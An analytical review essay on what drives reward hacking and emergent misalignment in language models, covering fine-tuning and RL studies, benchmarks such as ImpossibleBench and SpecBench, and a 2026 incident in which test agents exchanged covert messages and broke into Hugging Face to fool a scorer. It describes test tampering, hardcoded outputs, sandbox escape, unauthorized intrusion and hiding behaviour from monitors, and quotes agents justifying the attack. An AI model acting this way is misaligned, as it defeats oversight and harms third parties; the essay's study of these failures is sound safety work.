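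There is some evidence inside the models that training changes how badly they behave. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training that made it misbehave, and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening the pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

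Someone who blames pressure could reply that permission reduces how far RL has to move the model. Making an answer almost certain takes about 6.9 nats of KL divergence if the model initially gives it with probability 0.001, but 0.7 nats if the prompt has already raised the probability to 0.5. A result in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) fits this reply, though it comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. Prompts worked better as inoculation if they brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training.

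But Jose and Stastny also tried making the model more willing to cheat by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking and learned to cheat sooner during RL. Yet its copies ended up more misaligned, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for copies that had learned to cheat without the documents or permission. The documents had already made the model somewhat worse before RL, and RL made it worse still. Learning to cheat sooner therefore isn't enough to prevent the wider misbehaviour.

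Giving a model permission to misbehave during training doesn't always work, either. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on the smaller OLMo model and saw no clear benefit. Copies trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour in the blackmail and trading scenarios. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that the method can also hide misbehaviour. In one experiment, copies of GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code under a prompt telling them to be malicious. The prompt reduced misbehaviour in standard tests, but the copies still misbehaved under certain other prompts, including harmless ones.

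### Bad examples are enough

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that this kind of misalignment can arise without RL, so developers can't rule it out by sticking to imitation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model received no reward and only had to imitate the answers.

After fine-tuning on insecure code, the model wrote insecure code and also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause this, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. The educational framing works much like permission to cheat, because writing flawed code for a class is little evidence of malice.

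The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the larger OLMo model on insecure code, its average rate of misbehaviour rose by only about 4 percentage points. A modest amount of training to imitate bad examples therefore harmed that model about as much as RL on tasks it could cheat on.

Wang and colleagues extended the experiment to other kinds of bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. The copies that learned from incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, and the others didn't. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

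They then repeated the comparison with RL, training OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded either accurate or inaccurate answers. Rewarding inaccurate answers made the model misaligned in many of the areas they tried, and the misalignment grew as training went on. All but one of the models eventually earned nearly the highest possible reward, so the optimization generally succeeded with either grader, and the difference in misalignment came from which answers the grader rewarded.

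Neither comparison held capability exactly fixed. A model that learns to give wrong medical advice may also lose some of its ability to give correct advice. For each RL-trained model, Wang and colleagues tested the latest version that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time. That rules out a general breakdown, but coherent models can still differ in capability.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a cleaner test in this respect, in which reward models were trained on 1,000 pairs of answers with the harmful answer marked as better. Before this training, the reward models never preferred the harmful answer. Afterward, one of them preferred it in 86.0% to 97.3% of cases, across seven subjects that the training hadn't covered. Harmless training of the same kind didn't have this effect, and scores on a general test of reward models stayed largely the same. A reward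 model only scores answers, so the change did no harm by itself, but anyone who used the retrained model for RL would have been rewarding a language model for harmful answers.

The misalignment can also be easy to undo. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 200 harmless examples, and the misalignment disappeared from their tests. Training on so few examples probably didn't remove much ability, which again suggests that a model's behavior can change a lot while its capability hardly changes. But *Conditional misalignment* shows that a model that passes the standard tests may still misbehave under a different prompt, so the misalignment may not be entirely gone.

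### Rewarding a model for not wanting power

If the choice of reward can make a model behave worse, it should also be able to improve its behavior. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, Anthropic, 2023) was an early test of whether RL could reduce statements in which a model expressed a desire for power or for its own survival.

Researchers started with a language model of 175 billion parameters that had already had some RL for helpfulness. They trained three copies of it for 500 steps on the same prompts, each with a different reward model. The first rewarded the answers that an AI judge considered best for humanity. The second combined those judgements with human ratings of helpfulness. The third combined the same kind of helpfulness ratings with more conventional judgements about harmful content.

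The researchers then asked 65 questions that an earlier model had repeatedly answered badly. One question was what the model would do if others might take away something it needed to survive. The copy with the conventional reward suggested hiding it and building power to deter others. The copy rewarded for helpfulness and the good of humanity said it wouldn't use deception or harm to survive. Both copies rewarded for the good of humanity also expressed significantly less interest in power, survival and wealth on a set of multiple-choice questions.

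Crowdworkers found the copy rewarded for both helpfulness and the good of humanity about as helpful as the conventional one. Helpfulness isn't the same as capability, but this suggests that the reward changed what the model said about power without making it much less useful. The copy with no helpfulness reward became less useful because it grew evasive after about 250 steps, an example of the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

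The results are weaker evidence of what the models would do if they had a chance to gain power, because Kundu and colleagues measured only what the models said. They also scored the answers to the 65 questions with another model trained to give such statements low scores. The multiple-choice results are less impressive than they look, because the copies rewarded for the good of humanity tended to answer "no" when asked whether they would make a given statement, even one about welcoming immigrants. They seem to have learned to avoid expressing any preferences, which would reduce stated power-seeking even if nothing else had changed.

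### Does ordinary RL make models seek power?

RL on checkable tasks doesn't reward or punish statements about power. By Bostrom's argument, it might still encourage instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown, if it makes a model better at pursuing outcomes.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether RL-trained language models are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks that give a model the chance to, for example, evade shutdown, copy itself or hide unwanted behaviour. Comparing RL-trained models with others can't by itself separate the effect of training from the effect of capability, because RL on reasoning usually makes a model better at planning too.

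*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training. After supervised fine-tuning, another language model classified 25.0% of its answers as showing instrumental behaviour. DPO raised this to 38.2%. During RL on problems with checkable answers, the rate reached 46.1% at step 200, then fell to 11.8% by the end.

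The peak may be partly chance, because the rate was 34.2% at the checkpoint before it and 38.2% at the one after. Also, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak. The overall fall is more convincing, because 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental behaviour between the end of fine-tuning and the end of RL, and 3 started. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

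The fall is still smaller than it looks from the rates, which count an answer as instrumental if the judge scored it 0.5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score fell only from 0.30 to 0.22. Alparslan and colleagues also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so if RL taught the model to reason for longer, some answers after RL may have ended before the model reached a decision.

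Capability wasn't fixed in this experiment, since the RL was meant to make the model better at reasoning. But that makes the fall more surprising if RL or capability increases power-seeking on its own. By the end, the model had been through more RL and was more capable than at step 200, yet its score was about a quarter as high. This is consistent with the pressure hypothesis if the reward for correct answers had few flaws that the model could exploit.

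A model's tendency to seek power also depends heavily on its instructions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) compares versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on InstrumentalEval. With a prompt that encouraged instrumental behaviour, the base model showed it in 65.9% of answers and the version trained to follow instructions in 71.8%. With a discouraging prompt, the rates were 23.5% and 4.2%, and a third version, trained for longer reasoning, scored 9.9%. Training had mainly changed how well the model obeyed. A few words in the prompt made a bigger difference than all the RL in the OLMo experiment.

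### What was the baseline for finding loopholes?

RL can also train a model to exploit rules written for people. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), an RL-trained model that was not told to look for loopholes found 61.25% of a set that real regulators later closed.

Liu and colleagues took 32 sets of real rules, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and built simulations that scored plans by their results. In one, a traveller scores higher by paying less for a flight. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, proposed plans and received more reward for beating the best score so far. Whenever it succeeded by using a loophole, the researchers' software added a rule against that loophole, so the model had to find another.

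The 61.25% figure means little without a baseline, so Liu and colleagues gave an untrained copy of the model the same number of attempts. They used three methods that left its parameters unchanged: best-of-n, repeated prompting that showed the model each new rule, and evolutionary search that combined and altered earlier plans. They tested the real rules, 20 invented sets of rules, and 20 versions of those invented sets placed in fictional worlds.

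| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, untrained | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting, untrained | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, untrained | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| RL | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real rules, RL found only 7.5 percentage points more of the loopholes than best-of-n. The starting model could already propose more than half of them, perhaps partly because it had read about them. In the fictional worlds, best-of-n beat RL by 8.5 points. Most of the headline result therefore comes from what the model could do before RL and from many attempts at earning a high score.

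RL did have other effects. More of its plans matched a known loophole in the real rules (90.85%, compared with 84.34% for best-of-n). In a social media simulation, its highest score was about 25 times the best score from repeated prompting. What it learned also carried over to new rules. The best version trained only on real rules found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in the other two sets than models trained directly on those sets.

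None of this shows that RL made the model more willing to do harm. A model that finds more loopholes may just have become better at the task, and the untrained copy was almost as willing to try. That copy often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked for a high score. To separate willingness from skill, researchers could train another copy for just as long, but reward it for fulfilling the rules' purpose, then test both trained copies on tasks with the same loopholes.

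### How much depends on the strength of optimization?

The strength of optimization does seem to matter once training favours bad behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' RL experiments, models rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned the longer they trained. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. In the runs they had prepared with documents, it stopped rising once the model cheated on every attempt. By then, every attempt earned about the same reward, so RL had almost nothing left to strengthen.

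*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* roughly compares training methods using the same starting model and the same harmful material. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preferred the harmful answer in 24.8% of pairs. Training it to imitate harmful answers raised this to about 55%, and DPO, which also pushes the model away from the harmless answers, raised it to between 66.8% and 71.2%. Imitation alone therefore produced about two thirds of the increase seen with DPO. The rest may not all be due to stronger pressure, because DPO also gave the model more information by showing it which answers to avoid.

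Attempts to weaken the pressure have had smaller effects. Golechha and colleagues expected somewhat more misalignment without a KL penalty, but the smaller OLMo model misbehaved 4.0% of the time with no penalty and 4.3% of the time with the strongest penalty in that test. The penalty slowed the learning of exploits but didn't reliably prevent it. Liu and colleagues found that KL limits made little difference to how many loopholes their model discovered. In three of their simulations, the most effective change was to make the model's attempts less varied, which reduced the share of loopholes it found from 70% to 57%.

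Changing what a model is rewarded for or shown in training has had much larger effects. Rewarding right answers instead of wrong ones prevented the misalignment in o3-mini, and presenting insecure code as educational prevented it in GPT-4o. Giving Llama permission to cheat also prevented it, even though the model cheated just as much. In these experiments, the content of the training mostly determined whether a model became misaligned, and the strength of optimization affected how misaligned it became.

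The simple pressure hypothesis is inadequate, since strong optimization can leave a model better behaved and training on a few thousand examples can make one worse, even without RL. The simple capability hypothesis also doesn't explain why copies of one model behave so differently. But because the copies all have roughly the same abilities, experiments on them can't test how much capability adds to the damage a misaligned model could do.

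## Do more capable models exploit flawed objectives more, or less?

Greater ability helps an AI model do a task properly, but it also helps the model find flaws in the scoring. A more capable model could therefore be like a strong student, who has less reason to cheat in an exam than a weak one but would probably be better at it. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of model that behaved almost alike, so we would need to test models with a wider range of abilities to find out which effect is larger.

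### Agents that learned only from rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave agents of different abilities the same flawed rewards. They wrote nine such rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment, and for the video game Riverraid. They used RL to train neural networks of different sizes on each reward, with the largest networks 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

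In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars that needed to merge onto a highway. The true objective was mainly to keep journey times short, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars before they could merge. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and letting in one more slows everyone to 28. The average speed is 28 if the car merges and 28.6 if it stands still, so the agent gets a higher reward for stopping the car, even though this leaves its passengers stuck.

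For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five cases, it fell abruptly once the networks passed a certain size. Someone who had tested only the smaller agents would have had little warning of the drop.

One of the five cases, the diabetes simulation, is debatable. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward fell because Pan and colleagues defined it by cost. In Riverraid, larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more. The game's score was the true objective, although the agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible.

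Pan and colleagues also trained some agents for longer and gave others better observations or finer control. They count all of these, along with network size, as "optimization power". That definition combines two things this question needs to separate, since longer training adds pressure while better observations add something closer to capability. The results for network size are the most useful here, but they come from agents that learned only from rewards. The traffic agent's training included no information about passengers wanting to arrive. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, and larger ones may capture it better.

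### Larger models trained on the same flawed reward

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on models that read images and text. They trained four sizes of the Qwen3-VL model to answer harmless questions about a picture and refuse dangerous ones.

They tried three rewards. The first checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals, so a model could score well by refusing everything. The second also looked for keywords from a correct answer. The third added credit for mentioning things in the picture, which it also checked by keyword. A much larger model then judged how often the answers exploited the reward:

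| Parameters | Form only | Answer keywords | Answer and picture keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models exploited every reward less, the opposite of the traffic simulation result. A likely reason is that the exploit was easy this time and the real task was hard. Any model can refuse to answer, but telling a harmless picture from a dangerous one takes skill. In the traffic simulation, even small networks could do the real task of merging, but only larger ones learned the exploit of stopping the cars.

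A better reward could make up for a large difference in size. The 4-billion-parameter model exploited the second reward less often than the 32-billion-parameter model exploited the first. The third reward used more information than the second but led to more exploitation at every size, because a model could earn the extra credit by naming objects without using the picture properly.

Although the rates fell, RL with a flawed reward still made many of the largest model's answers worse. With the first reward, 54.9% of its answers were worse than those of a copy given only supervised fine-tuning. With the second, its answers improved on average, but 26.4% still got worse.

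Size helped less when the reward was extremely bad. Yao and colleagues gave models 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else, so a model gained nothing by understanding the picture. They tested three RL algorithms on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The rate of exploitation stayed at 67% to 68% at every size with RLOO and between 48% and 53% with GRPO. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% to 45.5% as the models got larger.

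This is the cleanest evidence about capability in language models, because the models of different sizes shared a design and a training method. But it covers only one family of models, and the judge was another Qwen model rather than a person.

### Passing the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also found less exploitation in stronger models, this time in programming. Its 30 tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads data files to an operating system core of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written description and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the description requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test does both in one query.

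Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse than stronger ones on the hidden tests. The gap was therefore smaller in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge, though it didn't disappear in the best of them. Claude Code, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points.

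Some of these gaps came from blatant cheating. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. The agent instead worked out the right outputs for the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gaps came from programs whose features worked separately but not together, like one database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An honest but mediocre programmer could have written that database, so much of the advantage of stronger models may come from better programming rather than less cheating.

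The fake compiler is better evidence about optimization pressure than about capability. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever program scored highest on the visible tests, so it kept the fake compiler instead of the real one.

In an earlier version of the work, Zhao and colleagues had three leading models repeatedly revise graphics-chip programs to make the programs faster. They compared how often a program ran faster in isolation with how often it sped up the larger job it was part of. The gap between the two rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds to 57.8 after 100. The models' parameters didn't change between rounds, so the gap grew because of more searching.

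### When cheating is the only way to pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that the answer is 2 while a test demands 3. In the main experiments, they told models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. A model could pass only by breaking these rules, which let the researchers distinguish cheating from bad programming.

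More capable models generally cheated more on tasks that involved repairing real software. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of one set and 54% of another, in which two tests contradicted each other. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is older and less capable.

The kind of task and the wording of the prompt made an even bigger difference. On short, self-contained problems with one altered test, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. On short problems with contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one. These prompts made no significant difference to scores on the original problems, so the drop in cheating did not come from making the model noticeably less capable. On the software repairs with contradictory tests, letting GPT-5 hand a faulty task back to a person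 reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%.

### Less need to cheat, but more skill at it

These results could fit together if models cheat mainly when they can't succeed honestly. Suppose a model always tries the honest way first. Then

chance of cheating = (1 − h) × c × w

where h is its chance of succeeding honestly, c is its chance of finding an exploit if it looks for one, and w is its willingness to use it. Capability raises both h and c. Suppose that c is 0.3 for a weak model and 0.8 for a strong one, and that w is 0.5 for both:

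| Tasks | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (h = 0.4 for the weak model, 0.9 for the strong one) | 9% | 4% |
| Impossible (h = 0 for both) | 15% | 40% |

The strong model cheats less than the weak one on ordinary tasks and more on impossible ones, though both are equally willing to cheat. If people gave the strong model harder tasks, so that it too succeeded honestly only 40% of the time, it would cheat 24% of the time. People tend to give better models harder tasks, so cheating could become more common even if every new model cheated less on the old ones.

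*SpecBench* provides some support for this. The gap between the worst tenth of runs and the rest grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program length. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and these gaps include failures that didn't involve exploiting the objective.

*ImpossibleBench* is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which harder tasks always lead to more cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more when the original task was easier. They suggest that a model has to understand a complicated program even to cheat on it. Difficulty would then lower c as well as h in the formula. That makes the explanation consistent with this finding but less useful, because it can fit almost any result unless someone measures h and c separately. Researchers could do that by putting the same easy exploit into tasks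 of different difficulty and giving them to models of different ability.

The traffic simulation doesn't fit at all. The larger networks stopped the cars because this earned more reward than merging, not because merging was too hard for them. Faking the timer likewise earned more than an honest solution. A set of tests has a maximum score, so a model that can earn it honestly gains nothing by cheating, but average speed can keep rising.

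### Why comparing released models settles so little

METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer.

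METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

The model that cheated most was not clearly the most capable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts GPT-5.6's 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. The larger problem is that cheating affects how capability is measured. If a benchmark counts exploits as successes, models that cheat more will look more capable, and cheating will seem to increase with capability even if it doesn't.

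One detail does fit the idea that models cheat when honest work is too hard. After METR excluded attempts with cheating, it had no data for several of its long tasks, so Sol must have cheated every time it tried them. But METR also warns that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

The UK AI Security Institute found no clear trend in cheating when it tested five models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. According to the news site The Decoder, successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1% of runs (GPT-5.4), 11.4% (GPT-5.5) and 12.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

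A later comparison seems to show the opposite. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in 29.2% of simulation runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, both earlier OpenAI models (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Astra is also much better at cyberattacks. In another AISI test, it broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol never did (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

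The rates include only completed attacks, so Sol's lower figure could reflect less skill, more restraint, or both. Astra may also have noticed that it was in a simulation, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

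In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI says that Astra was significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions while browsing or doing office work. In another OpenAI test, Sol tried to attack off-limits systems and Astra did not. Which model behaves better can evidently depend on the setting.

Even if all the test results agreed, comparing Astra with Sol couldn't isolate the effect of capability, because developers usually change several things between releases. A new model may have had more RL, different training tasks, and extra training to correct what its predecessor did wrong. That extra training could hide a harmful effect of greater capability. It may also be why the newer Claude models cheated less in *ImpossibleBench*.

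A low rate can also mean that a model hides its behaviour better. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, METR found Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. Zhong and colleagues found that other AI models caught 42% to 65% of the cheating on software repairs. Some of the cheating they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

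### Do capable models fail consistently or erratically?

A model that makes random mistakes is less worrying than one that makes the same wrong choice every time, because pursuing a harmful goal over many steps takes consistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore asked how much of a model's error is consistent. They used a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

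Hägele and colleagues gave models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and had them attempt each one at least 30 times. Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. They measured how incoherent the failures were by the share of the error that came from variance.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

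Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

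That conclusion is reassuring about goals a model develops by itself, but much less so about flawed objectives. The right answers in these experiments were clear, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training objectives differed meaningfully from what people wanted. They worry that if the objective is wrong, the consistent error it causes will come to dominate as models improve.

Suppose a flaw in the objective adds 1 to the squared bias, and there is no other bias. A weak model with a variance of 9 has a total error of 10, and 90% of it is random. A stronger model with a variance of 0.25 has a total error of only 1.25, but 80% of it comes from the flawed objective. The stronger model is much better on average, but it also pursues the wrong objective much more reliably.

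Developers can reduce random errors by averaging several answers. When Hägele and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging would therefore not fix a flawed objective. Averaging is also hard to use when a model acts in the world, because the model usually can't undo its first attempt and try again.

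## What do the unauthorized actions by AI agents in 2026 show about the cause?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. The break-in led OpenAI to pause some of its training. Hundreds of agents worked on it together for days, so it doesn't look like the erratic failures that Hägele and colleagues expect from advanced AI.

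According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn security flaws into working attacks. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately, without open internet access.

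Researchers from METR and Redwood Research report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other. In less than a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

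### What the agents were looking for

Within hours, the agents had worked out the correct flags without breaking into the practice programs. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer, the software that marks the test, would check how they had got the answer, so they didn't simply submit the flags. They spent the next few days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in search of clues. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags.

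Earlier accounts gave a different motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes a search for solutions. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. AI systems classified the agents, and METR did not have time to check the results carefully. But on either account, the agents were trying to pass the test.

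The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

In the earlier formula, cheating depends on whether a model can succeed honestly, whether it can find an exploit and whether it is willing to use one. Explanations of the Hugging Face attack differ over which of these mattered most. RL may have made the agents more willing to cheat, or they may have become capable enough to act on a tendency that AI systems have long had. Or OpenAI may have put them in a situation where they couldn't succeed honestly and could see other agents cheating.

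### Evidence that RL taught it

After the attack, OpenAI used AI tools to review millions of attempts from past training and testing. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one RL run behind the main model, the agents also increasingly probed parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to touch.

Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the machine to change the time, and reinforcement learning rewarded that too.

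Agents had also started leaving each other unauthorized messages during training. The overall rate of such messages stayed roughly flat during the run that OpenAI examined, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the behavior grew out of training in which agents earned reward by collaborating through an approved tool.

All this fits the pressure hypothesis well, but RL also made the model more capable. A more capable model may notice more places to probe, even if it is no more willing to break rules. The training tasks may also have changed during the run. OpenAI counted behaviour in old records, so we can't separate these possibilities using the trend it found.

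Several agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the other agents. Many of them believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But others had a lot to lose, and some described what they were doing as altruistic. One agent considered emailing a real person to ask for access to data, but asked the group first. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulative. If RL produced the agents' behaviour, they learned something broader than maximizing their own score, and they kept some restraint.

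### Evidence that ability made the difference

OpenAI points out that AI systems have exploited flawed scoring for at least a decade. In 2026, the same tendency could do more damage.

On May 8, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't reach. It tried to get onto the internet, and did no harm only because it failed. By May 26, other agents had gotten onto the internet, and in July they took over parts of another company's working systems.

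The agents' numbers mattered as well as their individual ability. Suppose 700 agents each have a 0.01% chance of finding a way into a company's systems, independently of each other. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999⁷⁰⁰ = 7%

If each agent's chance rises to 0.5%, the group's chance rises to 97%. Once one agent finds a way in, it can tell the others. METR thinks the group did things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone.

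The 95% share doesn't show that the internal model was more inclined to attack than Sol. OpenAI hasn't published how many agents of each kind it launched, so outsiders can't compare the rates. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale, but that doesn't establish that they were equally capable.

The agents' ability explains why the attack succeeded, but it explains less well why they attempted it. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving the task, and many of the agents recognized that Hugging Face was off limits. METR found only three to six cases in about 1,300 transcripts where an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

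### Evidence that the set-up was at fault

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, which is 22% of them, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had:

(93% ÷ 198) / (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join the discussion if OpenAI let them reason for longer. The longer reasoning added optimization pressure at run time without changing the model's weights. An agent that had to stop after an hour would have had less time to run out of honest approaches and start looking for dishonest ones.

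The missing safeguards mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings at the time and failed to act on others. Monitoring could have stopped the attack without making the agents less inclined to try it, whereas better instructions seem to have changed what the model tried to do.

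The agents also influenced each other. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) compares them to crowds in an emergency, which develop their own rules without anyone in charge, and describes how the agents copied each other's conventions for organizing the work. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Over 90% of the agents that were already active on the message board joined the attack. That figure doesn't measure peer influence, because agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Measuring peer influence requires an experiment that involves randomly choosing which agents see others cheating.

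### Copying a colleague's shortcut

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with released models whose weights stayed fixed. Each agent got a problem from ImpossibleBench with a faulty test, and could either report the test or break the rules to pass it.

Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

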